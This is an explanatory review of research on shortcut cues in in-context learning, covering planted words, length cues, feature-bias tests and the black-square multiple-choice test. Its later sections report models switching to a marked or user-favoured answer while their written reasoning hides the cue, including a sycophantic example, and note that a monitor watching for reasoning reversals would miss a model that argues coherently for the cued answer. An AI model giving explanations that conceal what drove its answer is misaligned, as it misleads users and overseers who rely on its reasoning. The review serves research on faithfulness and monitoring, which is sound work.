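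A positive bias means that mentioning the topic pushes the model towards the positive label. On one set of restaurant reviews, the bias for food rose from 0.66 points with balanced prompts to 3.24 with biased ones. None of the 12 topics in the four review datasets shifted by more than 3.6 points, and at least three shifted in the wrong direction. Each figure averages only three choices of demonstrations, so this is weak evidence for a small effect.

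In the same study, fine-tuning on biased data had a much larger effect than biased demonstrations did. For DistilBERT, a small model, the bias for food on those restaurant reviews rose from −0.71 to 14.94 points. The researchers suggest that a few demonstrations aren't enough to establish a strong link between a topic and a label. However, they used different models in the two settings, which may account for some of the difference.

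Schoch and Ji found a clearer effect with text length. For each prompt they chose 16 demonstrations without editing them, taking the longest available texts from one class and the shortest from the other, and divided the test texts into six groups by length. Accuracy was lower for texts whose length did not match the demonstrations of their own class. For Llama 3 8B, an average difference of about three words was enough to lower accuracy on one inference dataset, and larger differences had larger effects. Tang and colleagues' sentence cue generally did less harm as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight, whereas the length cue began to matter at around eight and usually grew stronger with more.

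### Cues that already mean something to the model

Some added text lowers accuracy because of associations the model learned before it saw the prompt. Yuan and colleagues added true but irrelevant statements, such as "and green is not red", to the end of hypotheses. These statements can't change the correct label, but they contain negation, which often goes with the contradiction label in inference datasets. With three ordinary demonstrations, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 49.7%. A statement without negation, repeated five times, lowered it only to 69.7%. Negation lowered accuracy more than the longer repetition did in seven of the eight models, so the amount of added text can't be the main reason for the drop.

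A planted cue might take hold more easily when its meaning fits the answer it is meant to trigger. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes. The researchers planted search-related tags in factual training questions, then put the tags into mathematics problems, where searching is unnecessary. One such tag raised the model's search calls by 39.2 on the paper's measure for school arithmetic and by 19.9 for harder problems. Code-related tags planted in mathematics questions barely changed how often the model ran code on factual questions. But the tasks differed as well as the tags, so the tags' meaning may not be the cause.

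### Accidental cues in real prompts

Prompt writers are unlikely to end every positive example with "water" by accident, but they can easily introduce differences in style, length or formatting, for instance by taking the positive examples from a marketing page and the negative ones from support tickets. In tests by Tang and colleagues, symbols worked about as well as words, so a leftover asterisk or a missing full stop could also act as a cue, especially just before the label.

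*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes an accidental cue in visual puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to infer from a few examples how to transform a grid of coloured cells, and it proposed deleting the most frequent colour. The rule worked in the examples because that colour happened to be the grey of a template shape, but o3 had missed how the template related to the answer. A model trained to reason at length can still adopt a rule that works by coincidence, though one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

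Irrelevant details in the new input can change a model's answer even when the prompt has no demonstrations. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which they judged gender irrelevant. Swapping a single gender word changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. If most of the examples labelled "Yes" in a prompt described men, the model could learn an association between gender and the label from them, in addition to any it already has.

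Developers can look for accidental cues by grouping the demonstrations by label and comparing their origin, length, register, topic, punctuation and final characters. A feature that appears in only one demonstration is also worth checking, given the one-in-eight result.

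## Testing a cue against the meaning of the text

A drop in accuracy shows that a cue influenced a model's answers, but not which of two features the model would use if both explained the examples equally well. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) directly measured the tendency to use one feature over another in such cases, which they call a feature bias. They used properties that real texts already have, such as length or final punctuation, rather than inserting cues, and created the ambiguity by selecting which texts went into the prompt.

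In one prompt, every positive film review had the label 1 and every negative restaurant review had the label 0. Sentiment and topic explain these labels equally well. A positive restaurant review distinguishes between the two explanations, because its label should be 1 if the labels depend on sentiment and 0 if they depend on topic.

### Agreement in the prompt, disagreement in the test

Write h₁ for the function that labels a text by the intended feature and h₂ for the function that labels it by the alternative. Each returns 0 or 1. Every demonstration satisfies y = h₁(x) = h₂(x), and every test input satisfies h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). Applied to the "water" example, with 1 for Positive, the method sorts reviews like this:

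| Review | "water" | h₁ (meaning) | h₂ (cue) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Present | 1 | 1 | Demonstration |
| Negative | Absent | 0 | 0 | Demonstration |
| Negative | Present | 0 | 1 | Test |
| Positive | Absent | 1 | 0 | Test |

An anti-shortcut test contains only negative reviews with "water". Si and colleagues' method also tests positive reviews without it, in equal numbers.

If f(x) is the model's label for x, the score for a feature h is

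h-accuracy = (number of test inputs with f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test inputs)

The scores for h₁ and h₂ sum to 1 because there are only two labels and the two features give different ones on every test input, so each answer agrees with exactly one feature. A refusal or a third label would agree with neither, and the sum would fall below 1. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by taking whichever of the two labels the model assigned the higher probability.

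A model that always answers 1 scores 50% for both features here, whereas it could score 0% on an anti-shortcut test. But a 50% score can also come from guessing or from a one-sided cue rule. Suppose a model answers 1 whenever a review contains "water" and classifies all other reviews by meaning. It would follow the cue on half of the test inputs and the meaning on the other half, so it would appear to have no preference, even though the cue overrode the meaning every time it appeared. Separate scores for inputs with and without "water" would reveal this.

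### What two versions of GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues tested davinci, a base version of GPT-3, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations in random order, eight with each label. The labels were the digits 0 and 1, which don't indicate the task. For each pair of features, the researchers drew three sets of demonstrations and averaged the results on 1,200 test inputs. They also corrected for the models' general preference for one label.

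The table gives h₁-accuracy, the percentage of answers that followed the intended feature.

| Intended feature | Alternative | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation (! or .) | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| | The word "food" or "nice" | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| | Words in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| | Source (film site or Yelp) | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Entailment | Genre | 11.5 | 65.9 |
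| | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| | Length | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| | Negation | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| Answer to a yes/no question | Four features, such as passage length | 34.0 to 41.1 | 68.0 to 79.7 |
| Toxicity | Length | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| | Words in capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |
| | Group mentioned (gender, race, religion) | 47.9 to 53.0 | 42.0 to 50.9 |

Both models overwhelmingly followed sentiment rather than punctuation, length or single words. Averages could hide cases where a model follows a word only when it is present, but the single-word result limits how common these could be. Only 4.5% of davinci's answers followed the word. Even if all of them came from reviews that contained it, the word overrode the sentiment in at most 9% of those reviews.

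With topic as the cue, davinci split almost evenly between a review's sentiment and its source. On inference, it followed genre rather than entailment 88.5% of the time. Si and colleagues describe davinci as leaning towards shallow features on inference and question answering, but genre is hardly shallow in the way that punctuation is, because telling a government document from a novel requires some grasp of content. Word overlap, which it followed 69.5% of the time, is a better example of a shallow feature. Davinci split almost evenly between length and entailment, and it favoured entailment over negation, the classic accidental cue in inference datasets.

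A model may also fail to follow entailment because it can't recognise it. When Si and colleagues changed half of the demonstrations so that only entailment explained the labels, davinci's average score for entailment rose from 31.9% to 53.2%, barely better than guessing. Its apparent preference for other features may therefore mostly reflect an inability to do the intended task. Inability is a less likely explanation in question answering, because davinci's score for the correct answer rose from 38.2% to 68.8% when the labels were "yes" and "no" instead of digits.

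Neither model showed a clear overall preference for or against toxicity, with averages of about 46% for both, though davinci leaned moderately towards length and capitals. Even when the prompt pointed to toxicity, neither model's average exceeded 61%, so here too the models may simply have been poor at recognising what the annotators had labelled as toxic.

The instruction-tuned model chose the intended feature more often than davinci did in every inference and question-answering comparison. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks. But the two models also differed in pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

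### Telling the model which feature to use

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one feature or the other with four separate changes to the prompt:

- label words that suggest the feature, such as "short" and "long", sometimes with a brief question such as "End punctuation?";
- an instruction at the start that describes the feature and the labels;
- an explanation in each demonstration, between the text and its label, which names the relevant feature;
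- disambiguating examples, which replaced half of the demonstrations with texts that only the chosen feature labels correctly.

The first row below gives the average score for the chosen feature without any change. The other rows give the gain or loss in percentage points. The averages for the intended feature leave out sentiment, where the models had little room to improve.

| Change | Towards intended, davinci | Towards intended, text-davinci-002 | Towards alternative, davinci | Towards alternative, text-davinci-002 |
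|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on davinci, but they raised the rate at which text-davinci-002, which was trained to follow instructions, used the specified feature from 30.5% to 54.7%. Even when the prompt stated which feature to use, text-davinci-002 still used the other one almost half the time.

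The averages include both successes and complete failures. On reviews, three of the four changes raised text-davinci-002's score for the review's source from 7.6% to about 99%. For final punctuation, the same model's score rose from 0.9% to 2.0% with disambiguating examples, 3.4% with label words and about 15% with an instruction. Only explanations made a large difference, raising it to 49.5%. On inference, an instruction to judge by word overlap slightly lowered the overlap score.

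Si and colleagues suspect that models find features such as word overlap harder to recognise, but that can't fully explain the results for length. On reviews, using "short" and "long" as the label words raised text-davinci-002's score for length from 1.4% to 72.3%, so the model could judge length fairly well once the prompt named it. Eight examples whose labels fitted length and contradicted sentiment raised the score only to 23.9%. The model evidently had trouble working out from the examples that it should label by length.

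### What the examples can decide

When the demonstrations fit both rules equally well, they leave the prior odds between the rules unchanged. Any feature bias in the answers must then come from the model's existing biases or from parts of the prompt other than the match between texts and labels.

Natural labels rarely fit a rule about meaning perfectly, though. People disagree over whether a lukewarm review is positive, but not over whether it contains "water". Suppose the intended rule gives each demonstrated label a probability of 0.9, while the cue rule gives it a probability of 1. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of the cue by 1/0.9, and k demonstrations multiply them by

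(1/0.9)ᵏ

which is about 1.5 for k = 4 and 5.4 for k = 16. If the odds started at 20 to 1 for the meaning, they would still be 3.7 to 1 after 16 demonstrations, and it would take 29 to tip them towards the cue. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. They are not a model of any real system.

Examples seem to count for less as they accumulate, which is one reason for caution. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers in character, such as a narcissist's, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. They fitted its behaviour with a formula that adds the log evidence to the log prior odds, but in which the log evidence grows with N^(1−α) instead of N, where N is the number of examples and α lies between 0 and 1. The formula's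 predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. If α were 0.5, 16 demonstrations would count as four, and the odds in the illustration would shift towards the cue by a factor of 1.5 instead of 5.4. Overcoming odds of 20 to 1 would take about 800 demonstrations instead of 29.

A close fit doesn't establish that a model computes anything like Bayes' theorem, but it is a reason to ask what odds each hypothesis starts with. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models predicting the flips of a biased coin updated in a broadly Bayesian way, and that most of their errors came from poor priors. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) proposes that a more complex hypothesis starts with lower odds and so needs more examples. For a model trained on human text, "expresses a favourable opinion" may be a simpler hypothesis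 than "contains water", even though the second is much easier to write as a computer program. Si and colleagues' results with reviews fit that order better than the reverse.

Their punctuation result is hard to explain by ordinary updating. If the same figure of 0.9 applies to both rules, an example that fits punctuation and contradicts sentiment has a probability of 0.9 under the punctuation rule and 0.1 under the sentiment rule, which multiplies the odds for punctuation by 9. Eight such examples multiply them by 9⁸, or about 43 million. Yet text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 98% of the time. Either its prior probability for the punctuation rule was almost zero, or it learned very little from the examples.

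Smaller models from later years also tend to keep to the usual meanings of labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on demonstrations with flipped labels, as in marking every favourable review negative. The models agreed with the flipped labels somewhat more often, but only as their accuracy fell, and the rate at which they correctly applied the flipped meanings was zero.

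Models seem to pick up the set of allowed answers far more easily. Liu gave models demonstrations labelled with five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the true answer. A model can adopt a prompt's labels at once and still not follow its rule for assigning them. This is a good reason to test preferences between features with neutral labels, as Si and colleagues did, and to repeat the test with meaningful ones.

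### Newer models and stated instructions

The two GPT-3 models are several generations old, so their exact percentages should not be applied to current models. Newer studies address parts of the question without repeating the whole experiment. In Tong and colleagues' tests with Qwen3 models, the advantage of distinctive demonstrations over ambiguous ones generally grew as the prompt got longer, as Bayes' theorem implies.

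*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined activity inside models when the demonstrations fit more than one task. In some prompts, the task was to name a product's maker, but the demonstrations included pairs such as the missile Hwasong-6 and North Korea, which also fit the task of naming a country. Compared with prompts that used clear pairs such as Gmail and Google, these prompts weakened the internal signals for the maker task and activated components associated with the country task. A model that answers an ambiguous prompt wrongly may therefore have both tasks active at once, and need not have settled on the wrong one.

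The most recent evidence concerns instructions. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats a task description as a prior and measures its value as the number of demonstrations it can replace. In the experiment, the model is given a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and predicts the next one. Some prompts also describe where the distribution's unknown mean probably lies, for example near 510 with a standard deviation of 10. This description is worth 60²/10², or 36, of the listed numbers, so an ideal predictor that has seen four numbers should give the description 90% of the weight and their average 10%.

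Without reasoning before the answer, all five models tested this way, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, got less than a third of the value that the ideal predictor got from such a description. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal predictor. Gupta and colleagues had likewise found that observed coin flips outweighed a stated bias.

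Nguyen and colleagues then warned the models of a 10% chance that the description was wrong. This cut the description's value to the ideal predictor from about 35 demonstrations to 5, and nearly all of the remaining value depended on checking the description against the listed numbers. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 again matched the ideal predictor with reasoning, but without it the description was worth only about 1 demonstration to them.

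These are small numerical tasks with no planted cue, so they don't show whether the same models would choose "water" over sentiment, but they do suggest that Si and colleagues' interventions should be tested again with reasoning switched on and off. Demonstrations normally let a model check an instruction, but in a tied prompt they fit an instruction to judge sentiment and an instruction to look for "water" equally well. The model's choice then depends only on its prior preference and the weight it gives to the instruction.

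### Whether models prefer cues in general

Si and colleagues found models that nearly always followed sentiment rather than a surface feature. In the same year, Tang and colleagues called models "lazy learners" for following surface features. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Tang and colleagues | Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 and OPT | Two versions of GPT-3 |
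| Alternative feature | Mostly inserted words and sentences | Properties the texts already had |
| Demonstrations | 4 in the main tests | 16 |
| Labels | Meaningful words | 0 and 1 |
| Measure | Accuracy lost | Share of answers that follow each feature |

Some of the disagreement comes from the difference in measures alone. Accuracy on an anti-shortcut test is the same as h₁-accuracy on inputs that carry the cue, so Tang and colleagues' results can also be read as preferences between meaning and cue. The OPT models scored above 50% in all 16 combinations of model and dataset with the word cue, and in 11 of 16 with the stronger sentence cue. By Si and colleagues' standard, these "lazy" models mostly went by meaning, even though the cue lowered their accuracy. If the test sets also contained unaltered reviews with the target label, the scores would overstate how often the models went by meaning.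 GPT2-large is the main exception. With the sentence cue, it followed the meaning in fewer than 16% of reviews on all three datasets.

The difference may arise because an inserted word doesn't belong in the text and is therefore more conspicuous than a full stop. Position doesn't explain it, because GPT-3 ignored final punctuation even though it came immediately before the word "Label" in Si and colleagues' prompts, as "water" does before "Sentiment". The labels don't explain it either, since "Positive" and "Negative" should have pushed Tang and colleagues' models towards meaning more than 0 and 1 pushed GPT-3.

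Models may also follow a cue because they are weak at the intended task. GPT2-large judged only 60% to 63% of clean reviews correctly, and davinci favored the intended feature least on inference, which it could barely do. Schoch and Ji's main evidence that models learn a length cue came from two datasets designed to be difficult, whereas Si and colleagues found almost no use of length on ordinary reviews. But weakness can't be the only cause, because the largest OPT model judged 96% of clean SST2 reviews correctly and the sentence cue still lowered its accuracy by 34 points.

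GPT-3 ignored exclamation marks, but GPT2-large did not prefer meaning, so a claim about whether models prefer cues or meaning should name the model, the two features and the prompt. To find out which of the differences matters most, an experimenter could test one current model on the same reviews with "water" and with final punctuation as the competing feature, use 4 and then 16 demonstrations, and report both the accuracy drop and the h-accuracy.

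## Marked answers in multiple-choice prompts, and whether models say they use them

A planted cue can also mark one of the possible answers. In the black-square test, each demonstration is a multiple-choice question with a black square beside the correct option. The final question has a square too, but it may be beside a wrong option. A short version looks like this:

| | Question and options | Answer |
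|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is 8 + 5? (A) 12 (B) 13 ■ | B |
| 2 | Which of these is a metal? (A) Copper ■ (B) Chalk (C) Wool | A |
| 3 | How many sides does a hexagon have? (A) Five (B) Eight (C) Six ■ | C |
| New | Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus ■ (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth | ? |

All three demonstrations fit both the intended rule (answer correctly) and the cue rule (choose the marked option). The intended rule gives B, and the cue rule gives A. Because people do mark correct answers, the square is a more plausible hint than the word "water" at the end of a review.

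Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this cue on ten models and had them reason in writing before answering. They counted how often the square changed an answer and could also check whether the written reasoning gave the square as a reason.

### How often the square changed the answer

The final questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The demonstrations were easy questions that the models could already answer. Chua and Evans asked each final question with and without the cue, and counted a switch when the answer changed to the marked option:

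switch rate = (answers that changed to the marked option) / (questions whose original answer was a different option)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched its answer on 43.5% of these questions, GPT-4o on 15.2% and DeepSeek R1 on 12.9%. Small changes to a prompt can also alter answers, so the researchers measured a baseline by adding "Please answer this question:" before each question. This addition changed only 1% to 4% of answers. The models got most MMLU questions right without a cue, so a switch usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

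As Chua and Evans describe the test, the prompt with the cue contained both demonstrations and squares, and the baseline prompt contained neither. The switch rate therefore can't show whether the models learned to follow the square from the demonstrations or would have switched as often with only a square in the final question. The four-condition design from the "water" experiment would distinguish these possibilities.

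Black-square prompts had been public since 2024, and newer models might have been trained on them, so the researchers also tried a white square. Nine of the ten models switched less often with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell by half, to 22.0%. This may be because the models were familiar with the black square, or because a filled box on a form means "selected" and an empty one does not.

### How often the reasoning gave the square as a reason

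In the second step, another language model, GPT-4o, judged only the switched answers. It read each response, copied out passages as evidence and returned a verdict of true or false. For a verdict of true, the response had to make clear that the cue had led the model to choose that option instead of another, and not just mention the cue.

The table shows six of the ten models. The admission rate is the percentage of switched answers that met the judge's standard. The last column multiplies the switch rate by the share of switches without an admission, which gives the percentage of questions on which the model switched silently.

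| Model | Switch rate, white square | Switch rate, black square | Admission rate, black square | Silent switches, black square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.2 | 12.9 | 25.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14.4 | 21.6 | 35.0 | 14.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 13.0 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 15.2 | 1.1 | 15.0 |
| Grok-2 | 19.7 | 25.7 | 3.9 | 24.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 | 43.5 | 3.1 | 42.2 |

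The first three are reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. They admitted using the square in 17% to 35% of switches, while none of the seven other models exceeded 4%. Admission rates are hard to interpret without switch rates, however. Gemini had the highest admission rate, but it switched without admitting it used the square on more questions than DeepSeek R1 and on nearly as many as GPT-4o.

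The rate of errors in which a model mentions no cue can fall while its overall error rate rises. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, about the colours of shapes in 50 scenes that it had judged correctly without a cue. When marks on the image pointed to a wrong answer, the model chose that answer in 44 scenes (88%) and mentioned no cue in 40 (80%). When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it in 49 scenes (98%) but mentioned neither cue in only six (12%). Most of the explanations that mentioned a cue now named only the written hint, and 41 of the 49 explanations still left out the marks on the image.

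Asking the model to acknowledge cues did not correct its answers either. On 40 matched scenes with both cues, asking it to cite visual evidence and acknowledge cues eliminated the six remaining wrong answers that did not mention a cue, but the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer 39 times, the same as before.

Chua and Evans suspect that training explains why most models don't say they used the marked answer. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores the whole response, whereas DeepSeek R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. As a rough test, the researchers had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that reached the same marked answer, where only one response acknowledged using the mark. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the response without the acknowledgment in 86% of Gemini's pairs and 95% of QwQ's. This evidence is indirect because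 GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers actually used.

### How far to trust the judge

Chua and Evans found that rewording the judge's instructions changed the admission rates by similar amounts for all models. They also looked for false admissions, in which the reasoning attributes the answer to the black square but the model would have given the same answer without it. When the three reasoning models attributed an answer to the square, the answer had switched in 68% to 88% of cases.

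A weaker judge can do much worse. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reused the judge's instructions with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. It agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the real admissions, and only 36% of the admissions it reported were real. When admissions are rare, a judge can agree with people most of the time by nearly always answering "false". A study that reports an admission rate should therefore also report how many real admissions its judge missed.

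This judge labeled nearly every switch by three small models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B) as silent when the cue was the black square. Silence was also common in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. Because the judge missed so many admissions, the true rates of silence may be lower.

The models that Chua and Evans tested were current in early 2025, and these later tests used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, so neither set of rates should be applied to the strongest models of late 2026. *Lie to Me* (2026) doesn't fill this gap. It tested reasoning models with a hint called "visual pattern", but that hint moves the chosen wrong answer to option A instead of marking it.

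### What a silent switch means

Many researchers call reasoning unfaithful if it omits a cue that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava object that written reasoning compresses a complicated computation and may just be incomplete. If so, they argue, a model that omits the cue in one response should sometimes mention it in another. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses with a switched answer would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 responses. When the cue was a black square, more responses barely raised the chance for any of the three small models, so incompleteness explains the omissions better for the professor's opinion than for the square.

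They also tested whether silent reasoning affects the answer at all. Let x be the question and c the model's reasoning without the cue, let x′ and c′ be the versions with it, and let p be the probability of the cued answer. The cue's effect then has two parts, which they averaged over questions:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the effect of adding the cue while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the effect of giving the model the uncued question together with reasoning it wrote with the cue present. In the small models, the indirect effect of black squares was generally larger than the direct effect. The reasoning evidently helped produce the marked answer even when it never mentioned a square. However, a one-sided argument for that answer would have the same effect, and readers still couldn't tell from it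 why the model had started arguing for that answer.

### Asterisks and the missing control

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran something close to the control that the black-square test lacks. They asked vision-language models which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. One of their cues was a pair of asterisks around an option's letter. Each question had two versions, one with the asterisks on the correct option and one with them on the wrong option. The difference in accuracy between the versions measured the cue's effect. The questions followed 25 demonstrations with the correct answers marked, 25 ordinary demonstrations, or no demonstrations.

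Many cues had large effects without demonstrations. Marked or otherwise biased demonstrations increased the effects for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but not reliably for the other models. These results pool the asterisks with written hints, reordered options and several visual cues, so the asterisks' contribution is unclear. But they make it likely that some black-square switches would also happen without demonstrations. Such switches come from the model's existing associations with the mark rather than from in-context learning.

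Showing reasoning models 25 biased demonstrations did not make them more likely to admit using the pattern. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models admit to using a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. Text-only models admitted to using cultural references more often than asterisks, and they admitted to using the cue least often when the correct answer always came first.

Results from two sets of photographs further support this. When models classified birds as water or land birds, they often said they had used the background. When they classified hair colour in celebrity portraits, where blond hair is more common among women, they almost never said they had used gender. This may be partly because gender usually affected accuracy less. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro the effects were similar, with accuracy differing by 7 points for the background and 5 for gender, while its admission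 rates were 70% for the background and zero for gender.

### Training models to disclose their cues

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that reveals how they respond to cues. A second model, the simulator, reads a question with a cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence more accurately, and training favours the new version over the old one. A model can't succeed by always claiming to rely on the cue, because that also leads to wrong predictions when the cue changed nothing.

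The cues included a user's opinion and a fake answer key. On natural language inference questions, the simulator recognised 87% of cue-driven answers from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Disclosure also improved for cues absent from training, but it hardly improved for cues against an option, such as a code comment calling it incorrect.

The training does not discourage models from following cues. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion and agreed with it, but did not say that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong, then said it would adjust its response to the user's view. This made the influence visible to readers, but the model still answered that the act wasn't wrong.

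### Whether following the square is a mistake

One view is that a model following the square has worked out what the user wants. One Gemini response in Chua and Evans's experiment included the statement that the pattern "suggests the user wants me to follow the format of the examples", and it gave the marked option even though its own calculation supported another. The demonstrations can't rule out this reading, because they fit the rule of choosing the marked option as well as they fit the rule of choosing the correct one.

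The opposing view is that the prompt is a request for the right answer, and a question of fact has only one. The published example prompt contains the instruction "Please answer this final question" and doesn't mention the squares. Someone who only wanted the marked option would have little reason to ask for step-by-step thinking.

A model may also treat the square as evidence about which answer is right. In one example, QwQ had to identify which step of an advertising campaign a couple had reached by putting up a yard sign for a candidate. Its reasoning repeatedly favored "participation" as the best fit. It then treated the square beside "legitimacy" as marking the correct answer and looked for a perspective it might have missed. Its final answer was "legitimacy".

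Deferring to a mark can be rational. Suppose that marks have been right in all four demonstrations and that nothing else is known about them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives the next mark a (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) chance of being right, or about 83%. If a wrong mark is equally likely to be on any wrong option, and the model considers the options it didn't choose equally likely, it should switch only when it is less than 83% sure of its own answer. Models that use the square as evidence should therefore switch mostly on questions where they were unsure, while models that take it as an instruction should also switch on easy questions.

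*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* measures harmful and helpful cue-following separately. Harmful following means giving up a right answer for a wrong cued one, and helpful following means replacing a wrong answer with a right cued one. An experiment that marks only wrong options can't detect helpful following, so every use of the cue looks like a failure.

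An explicit instruction would help to separate the explanations. An experimenter could run the same questions and squares with each of these sentences added to the prompt:

| Added sentence | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| "Take your time with each question." | Nothing (a control for the added text) |
| "Give the factually correct answer." | That the user wants the marked option whether or not it is right |
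| "I placed the last square at random." | That the last square is evidence |
| "Ignore the squares, which are only formatting." | Any legitimate reason to use the squares |

If the last sentence reduced switching to the baseline, the earlier switches probably reflected how the model had interpreted an ambiguous prompt. If switching continued, it would be an error under any of these views, because the user had ruled out the squares. The two middle sentences would show whether the model was using the square as an instruction or as evidence.

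Chua and Evans included similar instructions with two other cues. When the prompt argued for a particular option but asked the model not to be biased by the argument, models still switched on 6% to 19% of questions. When a demonstration gave a wrong answer to the final question itself and the prompt asked the model to ignore incorrect labels, models still switched on 7% to 25%. Neither cue was tested without its instruction, so the results don't show how much the instruction helped. An argument can also be a legitimate reason for a model to change its answer, unlike a square explicitly described as formatting.

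If a model switches to the marked option and its explanation presents the choice as the result of independent analysis, the explanation misleads anyone who relies on it, even if choosing that option was reasonable.

### Finding a cue without an admission

The simplest check is to remove the suspected cue and ask again, which requires no written reasoning. A single changed answer is weak evidence, because QwQ changed 4.0% of its answers when the researchers added only the harmless phrase, compared with a switch rate of 15.8% for the black square. Asking several times and moving the square to each of the other options gives stronger evidence. If the answer moves with the square every time, the square is almost certainly responsible.

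All of this requires already suspecting a particular cue. To look for cues, Tang and colleagues adapted LIME, which explains a prediction by removing parts of the input. They masked each token of a prompt in turn and measured how much the model's performance changed. On the anti-shortcut test, the planted word had a large effect even compared with the one or two most influential other words. They describe the approach only as a "promising tool", and they already knew which word to look for.

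An analyst who doesn't know the cue can't build an anti-shortcut test, because they don't know what to insert, and ordinary inputs without the cue may not reveal its influence. A high score shows only that a token matters. In a film review, "beautifully" should matter, so a person still has to decide which influential tokens are irrelevant to the task.

Masking one token at a time can also miss a cue that appears in several places. If four demonstrations each contain a square, masking one square leaves three, and in Tang and colleagues' tests a single demonstration with the cue was enough to do harm. Masking every copy of a symbol together would avoid this, but it wouldn't help with cues like writing style or text length, which have no single token to mask.

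A model's written reasoning can suggest that a cue influenced its answer even if the reasoning never mentions the cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues found responses that reasoned towards the correct answer and then abruptly gave the other one. These reversals were more common when a cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a monitor could flag them for a second run without the suspected cue. They were less useful for detecting visual cues, and a monitor looking for them would miss a model that builds a coherent case for the marked option.

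## Judging the claim that larger models rely more on planted cues

The switch rates for marked answers differed widely between models, but those models came from different developers and differed in much more than size. Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to follow a planted cue, which would be a case of inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models grow. Song and colleagues repeated the claim in their survey as a general finding about both acquired and instinctive shortcuts. The published results only partly support the claim.

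### Recomputing the averages

The table averages Tang and colleagues' results over the three review datasets (SST2, MR and CR). Drops are in percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop, word cue | Drop, sentence cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT2-large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT 1.3B | 87.8 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT 2.7B | 85.3 | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT 6.7B | 90.0 | 8.8 | 31.0 |
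| OPT 13B | 93.3 | 20.2 | 33.2 |

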